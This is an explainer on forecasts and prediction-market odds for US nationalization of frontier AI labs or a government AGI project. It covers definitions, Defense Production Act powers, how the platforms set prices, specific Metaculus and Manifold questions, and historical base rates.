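# Forecasts and prediction-market odds of US nationalization of AI labs or a government AGI project

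## What is being forecast, and where the odds come from

Since 2020, users of forecasting platforms and prediction markets have estimated the probability that the United States government will take direct charge of advanced artificial intelligence by taking over a company, starting its own programme, or ordering a company to act. The companies are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which develop the most capable AI models. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary between forecasting questions. Commentators often call all of this "nationalization", but forecasters need a narrower definition because someone has to decide whether the event happened.

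### Five events under one word

Hard nationalization means that the government owns a company outright or controls it comprehensively. Comprehensive control is harder to verify than share ownership, but it roughly means that federal officials, rather than a lab's directors, decide such things as which models to train, who may use them and whom to employ. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the outer edge of a continuum and calls hard nationalization a crisis option. One reason is that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be hard to settle quickly.

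Most of that continuum is soft nationalization, in which the government gains substantial control through board seats, permits, approvals or finance while the company stays private. The Cairo Review describes the likely American path as an escalation in stages. The first is visibility, in which labs report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and officials evaluate the models. The second is conditional permission, in which officials can hold back some deployments, restrict the release of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) or gain access to training runs. The third is operational integration, with classified development, government direction of computing capacity and heavy dependence on defense contracts.

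The essay concludes that soft nationalization is already underway in the United States. That is right if reporting and testing count. If soft nationalization requires substantial control, they probably don't, because an agency that only receives reports cannot stop anything. The answer then depends on how far officials have begun to grant and refuse permission. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about soft nationalization has to decide how much government involvement counts, and two careful writers could easily decide differently.

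A state AGI project is a single large programme, started or led by the government, with the aim of building AGI. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a project need not involve control of any existing company. The government could run it inside federal laboratories and leave the frontier labs alone, or hire them as contractors. If it absorbed them, that would also be hard nationalization. The words "single" and "aim" are the hardest parts of this definition to apply. Research grants from a dozen agencies don't qualify because they are not a single programme, and neither does a large programme that applies existing AI to science or defense, because its aim is not to build AGI.

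An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, can be much more limited than nationalization. It might require a lab to fill one contract or answer one questionnaire, while leaving its owners and managers in place.

The weakest event is an equity stake, government ownership of some of a company's shares. People nonetheless call it nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization begins with things like equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases, and that by this definition the nationalization of AI has already begun. But the stake that Kalash recommends carries almost no control. A ring-fenced public fund would hold it, with voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would get no special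 power over what the models produce. A government with 5 percent of the shares and no vote has a financial claim on the company and not much else. (It may also have a conflict of interest, as Kalash points out, since the same government regulates the firm and buys from it.)

The invented cases below show how far the five events come apart.

| Invented case | Hard nationalization | Soft nationalization | State AGI project | DPA order | Equity stake |
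|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress buys out every shareholder of a frontier lab | Yes | No, the lab is no longer private | No | No | Yes, all of it |
| A new law requires federal approval before a lab trains or releases a frontier model | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Department of Energy starts one programme to build AGI in its own laboratories | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The president orders a lab to fill a Pentagon contract ahead of its other work | No | Not by itself | No | Yes | No |
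| The Treasury accepts 5 percent of a lab's shares, without votes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All of these events are more likely if officials regard frontier models as a matter of national security, so news that raises the odds of one will often raise the odds of the others. But the probability of one event can't be used as the probability of another.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

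The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of the four was Title II, the power to requisition property, and the others covered wage and price ceilings, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit. Titles I, III and VII remain. This matters for any forecast that treats use of the DPA as one step short of seizure, because the act no longer contains the power to requisition property.

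Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can issue priority orders, which require a business to accept federal contracts for materials and services needed for national defense and to put them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A steel mill with such an order would supply the government before its commercial customers. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be an order for computing capacity or access to a model. Lawyers disagree about how much further the power reaches, for instance whether it could make a company drop its own conditions of use. This became a practical question in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act on Anthropic.

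Title III of the DPA covers production incentives, which are purchases, loans and similar support meant to expand domestic industry's capacity. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that President Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries in October 2026. A similar grant to a data-center builder would be a use of the DPA on AI in a loose sense, though the government would not have ordered anyone to do anything.

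Title VII contains general provisions, including one that lets officials demand reports and records from firms to learn what the industrial base can do. It also lets companies cooperate with the government and each other under voluntary agreements. Trump invoked the voluntary agreements provision for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

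The government has already used the information power on AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the DPA to require developers of powerful models to share information with the government, including safety test results, and companies to disclose large computing clusters. Until the Commerce Department set other thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a rule for regular reports, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the bureau had made the rule final. The Cairo Review sees the order's lasting effect as the principle that the government gets exceptional visibility into frontier models. A forecast question about whether the government will "use the DPA on an AI company" needs to state whether a compulsory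 survey counts or only a priority order does, because the 2023 episode is a precedent only for the survey.

The DPA also expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, then passed a law that November reviving it until 30 January 2026. The annual defense authorization act of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Most recently, a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, extended it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

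The DPA's main authorities therefore expire after 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. According to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (29 October 2026), a year-end deal on government funding and the many authorizations that expire around that date would likely be a broad package, a short extension into January or March 2027, or a mix of the two.

Four sections of the act would remain in force after a lapse because they have no expiry date. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them, including the sections on voluntary agreements and government review of foreign investments. Priority orders, production incentives and the information power, which are the parts that matter for an AI developer, would expire.

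### How a platform arrives at a number

Metaculus pools forecasts without any money. Each forecaster enters a probability, say 15%, and can revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a "community prediction", which is essentially a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. For questions about when something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates, and the site typically displays the median date.

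Forecasters earn a score, and the scoring rule rewards them for entering what they believe. On a yes-or-no question, the basic Metaculus score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event has a 40% chance and enters 40% scores about −32 points if it happens and +26 if it does not, for an expected score of about +3. Entering 20% instead, perhaps to look hard-headed, scores about −132 or +68, for an expected score of about −12.

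Manifold is a play-money market where users bet a currency called mana, which they cannot spend elsewhere. The price of a "yes" bet serves as the probability. Any user can create a question, so Manifold covers subjects that no commercial exchange would bother to list. Creators write the rules for their own questions, so the quality of the wording varies widely, and they usually decide the outcome too.

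Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. They bet against one another rather than against the house, as the law firm Steptoe explains in an analysis of disputed contracts. A "yes" contract typically pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract does the reverse.

Suppose a "yes" contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the chance of the event is *p*, the contract is worth *p* × $1 on average, so a buyer breaks even when *p* is 0.40. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects a 50-cent payout on average, so they buy "yes" and push its price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% values "no" at 70 cents and can buy it for 60, which pushes the price of "yes" down. The price settles where neither side wants to put in more money, which is why people read 40 cents as a 40% chance. This reading is approximate because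 fees, the wait for the payout and traders' attitudes to risk also affect the price.

### Resolution criteria, deadlines and thin markets

A number from any of these platforms is the probability that a question will resolve as "yes" under its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome. Turning a vague event into such rules is called operationalization. For "Will the US nationalize an AI lab?", the question writer has to settle which companies qualify, what share of ownership or kind of control is enough, which documents or news outlets count as proof, and who decides when the proof is mixed. If the criteria require majority ownership, a 5 percent stake does not count. If they require only that major newspapers describe an event as nationalization, the same stake could count, and forecasters are then partly predicting which words journalists will use.

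A prediction market can be hard to settle even when its question uses simple words. Before the February 2026 Super Bowl, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet about $57 million on who would perform at halftime. Cardi B appeared on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. As Steptoe recounts, Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung, even though millions of people had watched live. Kalshi therefore settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents to holders of "yes" and 74 cents to holders of "no". It is much harder to observe whether officials "control" a company.

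The event must happen by the question's deadline. If the deadline is 31 December 2026 and the event happens on 1 January 2027, the question resolves "no". A later deadline gives the event more time to happen, so a higher probability on a question that runs to 2030 may reflect only the extra years. The law can also shorten the time available. For example, a forecast about a new priority order by the end of 2026 has to allow for the chance that the president may lack the power to issue one in the last three weeks of the year.

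A thin market has so few traders, or so little money, that one person can move the price. This is easy to see on Manifold, where a formula sets the price from a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. In the simplest version of such a formula, the probability is the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool, and the product of the two quantities stays constant when someone bets.

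If a pool starts with 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, the probability is 50%. A bet of 50 mana on "yes" adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, and the bettor then takes out "yes" shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 "no" shares and about 67 "yes" shares, and a displayed probability of 69%. The same bet in a pool that began with 1,000 shares of each kind moves the probability only to about 52%. Real-money markets match buyers with sellers instead, but a single order can also make the price jump when few other orders are waiting. A wrong price may persist, because a trader who notices it can earn very little by correcting it.

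## 2020 to 2024: the first questions about a government AGI project

The earliest of these forecasts concern a government AGI project rather than the takeover of a company. Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The question opened on 20 July 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and runs until 1 January 2050.

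Of the two programmes in the title, the Manhattan Project was military and secret while Apollo was civilian and public, but they were similar in size. An April 2025 article in Lawfare put the cost of each at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year. US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so an AGI project of the same relative size would cost nearly $120 billion a year.

### A launch date and a winner

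Dated copies of the Metaculus pages show how the estimated launch date moved.

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Median launch date | Time left until that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 71 | 19 May 2028 | 3 years 5 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 89 | 22 November 2027 | 2 years 1 month |
| 26 October 2026 | 91 | 19 February 2028 | 1 year 4 months |

The median varied by no more than six months across these copies, but forecasters disagreed widely. At the end of 2024, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of a launch before October 2025 and an 18.5% chance of no launch before 2050.

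The October 2026 figure needs some care because Metaculus gave 10 July 2026 as the lower quartile, the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance of a launch. That date had already passed, and the question was still open. Some forecasters may have believed that an existing programme qualified and that Metaculus would eventually agree. More likely, many had made their forecasts long before and never updated them.

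If neglect is the explanation, removing the probability assigned to dates that have already passed gives a rough correction. About 30% of the probability was for dates before 26 October 2026, with 25% up to 10 July and perhaps 5% for the weeks after it. Half of the remaining 70% is 35%, so the corrected median is the 65th percentile of the original forecast. The original median was February 2028 and the upper quartile was July 2033. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates puts the corrected median in spring 2031, or somewhat earlier if the nearer years are more likely. The displayed date may therefore be two or three years too early.

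The other early question, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...?* (2021), opened on 5 November 2021 and concerns whether that group will belong to a government project. Around the end of 2024, it had 90 forecasters and a median of 10%, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 15%. The estimate was 11.2% with 94 forecasters in October 2025 and 11% with 97 a year later.

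A median launch date of November 2027 for a huge government project and an 11% chance that a government project builds the first AGI are compatible estimates. A government could launch a project and another developer could still build AGI first. The median also means there is only an even chance of a launch by that date.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that some government launches a project of this size before anyone builds AGI, and a 15% chance that such a project, once launched, builds AGI first. The chance of both is 9%. Adding 2 percentage points for government programmes too small to compare with Manhattan or Apollo brings the total to 11%.

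A 15% chance of winning is not obviously too low, since the government would be starting late. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, less than three years after their median date for the launch of a government project. The Manhattan Project took about three years to get from the Army's takeover in mid-1942 to the first test in July 1945, but it had no private competitors who had started years before.

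Contracts are another reason the two numbers can differ so much. If the government paid OpenAI to build AGI, it would have launched a project, but the successful research group would still be part of a private company, and someone would have to decide whether it was also "part of a government project". On a separate Metaculus question, 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation. Many forecasters who expect a large government programme could therefore still expect a company to do the work.

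Other questions about who gets there first produced similar numbers:

- In December 2024, 69 Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that the group would be part of a nationalized organization.
- In July 2025, the government's share was 15% in Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). "Transformative" usually means that the technology changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
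- In November 2025, traders on Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave a government or coalition of governments 9%. The market had 60 traders. If nobody reaches human-level AGI by 2030, it resolves for whoever has made the most progress.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people probably answered several of the questions. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, with a 12% chance for nationalized organizations and about 10% for government projects. The first should be lower, since nearly any nationalized lab that built AGI would count as a government project. But each question had fewer than a hundred forecasters, so a two-point gap means very little.

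None of these numbers is specific to the United States, either. The Metaculus question titles do not include a country, and a Chinese state laboratory that built the first AGI would also be a government project.

### Two definitions from 2024

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* turned the prediction into three tests, and a single US government project has to pass all of them:

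- At least 200 researchers from the core AGI team move to a secure location.
- The project is primarily in the domain of national security.
- The project's outlay on computing reaches a trillion dollars before the market closes.

On 16 December 2024 the market stood at 40%, with 38 traders. That figure is hard to defend, because the chance of passing all three tests can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one, and the third is extremely hard. It requires a trillion dollars over the four years from 2025 to 2028, which is $250 billion a year, or roughly twice the share of GDP that Manhattan or Apollo took. One trader who bet on "no" also called the conditions very high and singled out the trillion dollars.

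The price may be defensible because the rules don't specify who has to pay. By the end of January 2025, when the price was 35%, another trader on Manifold had suggested that the government might order technology companies to connect their data centers in one network, so that the military could train the largest model on a mixture of private and public hardware. If private spending on those data centers counted as an outlay "in the project", a trillion dollars would be much easier to reach. But the rule could equally mean new money for the project itself.

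Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, set a far lower bar in a list of forecasting questions he published in 2024. A Manifold user copied one of them as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. Carlini counts any government investment of $10 billion or more, or the equivalent, in a single project specifically aimed at AI. The project doesn't have to be secret. Small grants to various labs don't qualify, and neither would $10 billion that the National Science Foundation divided among academics.

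The question can also resolve "yes" without any American project to build AGI:

- China could start the project.
- The project's goal could be AI safety or some other use of AI, since Carlini does not require it to aim at AGI.
- A government could nationalize an existing lab worth more than $10 billion, or force several smaller labs to merge.

With the last of these, Carlini treats hard nationalization as one form of a "Manhattan Project". That is reasonable given Carlini's stated motivation, which was to find out whether governments will get seriously involved. But it means the price is at best an upper limit on the probability of a state AGI project in the United States.

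On 7 April 2025, the market had five traders, who gave 34% for "by 2026", 49% for "by 2027", 54% for "by 2028", 60% for "by 2029" and 75% for "by 2030". The odds rose by 15 points for 2027, 5 for 2028, 6 for 2029 and 15 for 2030. There is no obvious reason for the chance to be so much lower in 2028 than in 2027 or 2030, so a few small bets in a thin market are a likelier explanation. On 19 April 2026, Manifold showed seven traders, with 8% for "by 2026" and 77% for "by 2030".

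Comparing the two Manifold markets shows that at least one must be unreliable. Any US project that passed the trillion-dollar test would easily exceed Carlini's $10 billion threshold, so the strict event is a special case of the loose one. The strict market stood at 35% in January 2025 and the loose one at 54% for 2028 in April. If the prices had been right and the deadlines equal, about two-thirds of the futures with any $10 billion project in either country would also include an American one with 200 relocated researchers and a trillion dollars of computing. Hardly anyone would accept that if asked directly. A trader could have profited by betting against the strict market, but only in mana and after waiting for years.

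### The commission's proposal to Congress

In late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a government AGI project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commission defines AGI as AI that at least matches people in all cognitive domains and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the commission can only advise, and Congress did not have to respond.

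Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items the project needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings the government can attach to orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX orders first.

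Dean Ball (2024), in *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, explained that the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, for capacity in existing data centers and for AI models, as well as for more ordinary equipment such as electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to a command economy for anything the project needed, but the rating would not let the government seize private assets. The commission was therefore proposing a state AGI project that was backed by DPA orders and left the labs in private hands.

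A commenter in the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) nonetheless expected that government contracts would soon provide much of the revenue of the three biggest labs, and called this soft nationalization. The commenter then reconsidered, saying that the administration might pick one lab for political reasons, give it a great deal of money under a vague contract and hardly supervise it, so that the lab would depend on the government without being under its control.

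Ball also noticed that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and he suspected the recommendation was a trial balloon. The commission had not explained who would lead the project, whether the leading companies would have to merge, or whether their many foreign employees could take part. These details also matter to forecasters, because a forced merger could satisfy Carlini's rules on its own, while a network of contractors who stayed in their own offices would fail the relocation test in the stricter Manifold market.

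There was little reason to expect quick action. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that the commission's proposals are often not acted upon, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might advance some of those on trade. The commission's 2025 list began instead with a new federal entity for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

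When someone in the forum thread asked whether any prediction markets covered the recommendations, another participant linked to one by the Manifold user Bayesian about a Manhattan-like project in the United States, but noted that its trading volume was still small.

Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative by June 30, 2025* was tied directly to the commission's proposal. It would resolve "yes" if Congress passed legislation funding a large, coordinated AI programme comparable to the Manhattan Project. The original wording gave no amount. In January 2025 a trader asked whether $100 million for a Pentagon contract with OpenAI would be enough, and the creator settled on "$50-100 billion+". That range left it unclear whether an appropriation of $70 billion would count. After OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center plan,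 traders also asked whether a private venture would count, and the creator said it would not.

The Manifold market stood at 8% on 10 April 2025, with ten traders. By 24 May, five weeks before the deadline, it had fallen to 5%, with 13 traders. Even 5% may have been too high, given the size of the bill and that Congress still had to pass it.

### How one project would resolve

To see how these questions differ, suppose that in May 2025 Congress had openly approved $15 billion for a single Energy Department programme to build AGI. The researchers would have stayed at the national laboratories and companies where they already worked, rather than moving to a secure site.

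| Question | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony: launch of a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI | Probably not a launch | The aim fits, but the project is small beside either programme |
| Metaculus: first AGI from a government project | Stays open | "Yes" only if this project, or another government project, builds AGI first |
| Manifold: "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | No, unless the project changes greatly | No relocated researchers, and 1.5% of the required trillion dollars |
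| Manifold: Carlini's question | Yes | A single public project of more than $10 billion |
| Manifold: funding by Congress before July 2025 | No | Less than $50 billion |

The answer to Anthony's question is the least certain, and it depends on how one measures size. If the imagined programme spent its $15 billion in a single year, it would take about 0.05% of GDP, an eighth of the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took. It would be about half as large as the Manhattan Project when costs are adjusted for inflation, according to an estimate posted by a Manifold trader, which put the project's cost at about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $29 billion today.

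The GDP share seems the better guide to how seriously a government takes a project, because it shows how much of the country's output goes to it. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* (July 2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, also uses this measure. It identifies three features that people associate with an "AI Manhattan Project": the US government initiates the project, private AI resources such as computing power are consolidated, and investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. The $15 billion programme would have only the first.

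Newspapers would very likely have called the programme a Manhattan Project for AI anyway. At that point, one market would have been about to resolve "yes", while the news would have barely changed the odds in others.

### When the project is secret

Unlike the imagined Energy Department programme, which was public, the original Manhattan Project was secret. The government hid its money in the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945. A 1941 prediction market on whether the United States would start an atomic bomb programme by the end of 1943 would have resolved "no" at its deadline, because the government did not reveal the programme until August 1945.

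Traders saw that the same could happen with AI. One warned on Manifold that such projects tend to be secret, so any "no" resolution would be quite controversial. In the market on funding by Congress, a commenter pointed out that the budgets of highly classified programmes might stay hidden for many years, and cited Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for the government, as an example. The creator agreed and ruled that the market would resolve on what people knew around the closing date. Anyone who wanted to bet on a later revelation could open another market.

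This rule is workable, but it changes what the price means. The price now reflects the chance that Congress funds a project and the public finds out in time. If the chance of a secret or open launch by some deadline is 20%, and the public has a 50% chance of learning about it before then, the right price is 10%, which is half the probability of a launch.

Insider trading would not necessarily make the market price more accurate. An official who knew about a secret project and was willing to trade on it illegally would profit from holding "yes" shares until the deadline only if the project became public before then. If the official expected it to stay secret, the profitable bet would be "no".

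Larger projects are harder to keep secret. It would be very difficult to hide a trillion dollars of computing, with its power plants and chip orders, and colleagues would notice if 200 leading AI researchers disappeared to a secure site. Secrecy is therefore a fairly small problem for the strict Manifold market. It is a bigger problem for Carlini's question, because a $10 billion project is much easier to hide. The word "public" in that question's title may mean "publicly known", in which case a hidden project would not count. But it could also mean "government-funded", and then whoever resolves the question might have to rule on a project that nobody can confirm.

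The Metaculus questions avoid some of this because their end dates are far off. The launch question runs until 2050, so a secret project from the 2020s could still come to light before it closes. Metaculus does not plan to resolve the question about a government-built first AGI until the end of 2099, when the archives may well be open. But few of today's forecasters will be around to receive their scores, so they have little reason to keep their estimates up to date.

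## 2024: the arguments and the historical record behind the estimates

At the end of 2024, Manifold traders gave a 40% chance to a trillion-dollar American AGI project before 2029, while Metaculus forecasters gave about 10% to any government project building the first AGI. Such estimates reflected a dispute about how Washington would respond to rapid progress in AI. Forecasters could also start from the record of who had controlled important technologies in the past.

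### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Aschenbrenner's prediction rests on a chain of claims in *IV. The Project*:

1. AI improves too quickly to ignore. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs.
2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close, and the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027. A frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems on its own, could bring this about. So could the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.
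3. Officials decide that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will be a decisive military technology. They also decide that startups cannot protect it from spies and that private executives should not command it.
4. The government sets up a project, which is under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner compares the reaction he expects from the US government to AGI with its reactions to Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to act on the possibility of an atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, an advisory committee did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable,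 but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

If the mood in Washington turns in early 2027, these precedents imply quite different start dates for a project. At the speed of the Covid response, it would start that spring. A nine-month delay, as after the British finding, would put the start near the end of 2027. A delay of more than two years, as after Einstein's letter, would put it in 2029, too late for the prediction and possibly too late to build the first AGI.

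Covid is also a poor precedent for a government takeover of AI labs. In 2020 the US government spent enormous sums, bought vaccine doses in advance and paid for some of the trials, but it did not take over the vaccine makers.

This is why the step from alarm to a government project is the weakest in the argument. Much of the chapter explains why such a project would be better than leaving superintelligence to startups, but that matters to a forecast only if officials agree. Even if they agree, they could vet researchers, guard data centers and reserve the right to block a model's release without starting a project of their own.

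Aschenbrenner partly avoids the problem by defining the project loosely. He writes that it need not involve "literal nationalization", and that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Cloud companies, labs and the government could also form a joint venture, in which the labs merge more or less voluntarily. This loose definition makes the prediction more likely to come true, but also less specific. The Manifold market based on the prediction used its most demanding details instead, and stood at 35% in January 2025.

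Aschenbrenner also admits in the chapter that the timing is uncertain, and that officials may not understand what is happening until AI systems are already rapidly improving AI. If the government stepped in at that point, he would have been right about its motives. But a private lab might already have built the first AGI, in which case a question on whether the government built it would resolve "no".

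### Electricity never had a Manhattan Project

Even if AI advances as fast as Aschenbrenner expects and armies come to depend on it, his conclusion may not follow. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet the United States left most of the electricity industry in private hands. Steel, explosives and computing have broadly similar histories, in which the armed forces were customers but often not the largest ones.

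This was possible because the government only needed to keep the last few steps of weapons production secret. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government oversees much more of their supply chain.

The main question is therefore whether a frontier model is more like a finished weapon or like electricity, which an army can use only in combination with other things. Some evidence from 2024 supported the comparison to electricity. On SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a coding agent that combines a model with other software, solved 14 to 23%. If military uses are similar, the Pentagon could rent the same model as everyone else and keep only its own software and data secret.

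But the additional software, known as scaffolding, was also cheap. A few engineers at a startup could build a good version in a few months, and a rival state could presumably do the same. The training run is the hard part to reproduce, because it needs advanced chips and perhaps a $100 billion computing cluster. American export controls on chips suggest that officials already see it this way. Unlike a power grid, a trained model can be stolen by copying its weights, which would give a spy the result of all that spending.

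The risk that model weights could be stolen is the biggest weakness in the comparison with electricity, though it doesn't fully justify Aschenbrenner's conclusion. It gives the government a reason to impose strict security on the labs, but not obviously a reason to own them or run their research.

The comparison also mixes up the invention of a technology with its later use. Computing became a private industry, but the Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Pentagon paid for ARPANET, which grew into the internet. Computing shows that the government may leave a technology to private companies once it works, but it is much weaker evidence about who will build the first AGI.

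Whether the government could take charge late depends on the order in which AI capabilities arrive. If AI that can do many ordinary jobs comes years before AI that can do AI research, officials will have warning and time to bring the largest computing clusters under control. If both arrive at about the same time, many companies may already have the chips and knowledge to build research systems, and seizing one lab would achieve little.

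### Control by smaller measures

Proponents of the soft nationalization thesis agree with Aschenbrenner about the pressure on the government but expect a different response. They argue that private American labs lead in a technology that affects the balance of power, and that the government will seek more control over them as it grows more concerned about preserving American military and technological superiority. They expect it to add one measure to another, much like the stages in the Cairo Review's essay, and to take the labs over completely only as a last resort. Officials can stop at any stage if the existing measures seem sufficient.

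The case against a takeover is partly financial. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which made most AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. The big companies had also built their long-term plans around their AI labs, so removing a lab would damage the rest of the business and provoke a legal and political fight. Many policymakers also believe that private competition gave the United States its lead.

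The argument that nationalization would cost too much is weaker than it looks, because the government would not have to buy all of Google to take over its AI lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic were separate companies worth far less. In 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages. But both were failing, so their shareholders had little left to defend. The owners of a thriving lab would resist much harder, and many of its researchers might resign.

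A bigger problem is the assumption that smaller measures will satisfy the government in nearly all scenarios. Permits and inspections work if officials can keep up with the labs. *IV. The Project* concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but describes a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to act on ambiguous data. Officials might then want direct command, even if they were content with permits before.

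The thesis is also hard to test because it comes with no date or probability, and almost any new rule could count as another step toward control. A takeover would clearly count against it, as would a long period in which AI became much more capable and officials added no controls. Still, it generally suggests high odds of soft nationalization and low odds of hard nationalization.

Aschenbrenner's looser version of the project would fit much of this, since a Boeing-like contractor is a private company under substantial government influence. The main disagreement is over whether the leading labs will merge into one effort or keep competing under closer supervision.

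### A base rate from 27.5 technologies

None of these arguments produces a number. A base rate does, and a calculation from 2024 derived one from a list that Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, had compiled the year before. The list was meant to include technologies that resemble AGI in at least one of three ways:

- General-purpose technologies have many uses and eventually spread across the economy.
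- Ambitious technologies are ones that a serious scientific or engineering field explicitly tried to build, and did build.
- Dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful applications, especially civilian and military ones.

The list contained 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023. "Control" meant that the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with a company or another country could therefore count, but ordinary regulation could not. Some cases received a fraction because several groups had developed the technology under different arrangements. The electronic computer, dated to 1943, counted as one-third under US government control, the laser as zero, and the first synthetic virus, from 2002, as one.

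In total, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies, or 28%. The rate varied with the circumstances:

| Technologies counted | Cases | Under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| Expensive | 8 | 38% |
| Less expensive | 19.5 | 24% |

A case counts as "expensive" if the developer spent a share of GDP equivalent to more than $1 billion today. AGI will probably be expensive, so the calculation gave the eight expensive cases triple weight, which raised the overall rate from 28% to 31%.

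A separate adjustment accounted for international tension, using Metaculus forecasts of a 56% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years. If those ten years and 80% of later years were peaceful, the rate would be 20%. If the ten years were instead a cold war with China, and 70% of later years were peaceful, the rate would be 30%.

Shorter timelines hardly change the estimates. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, roughly ten years away. Using 75% instead of 56% leaves the peaceful estimate at 20% and raises the cold-war estimate to 32%.

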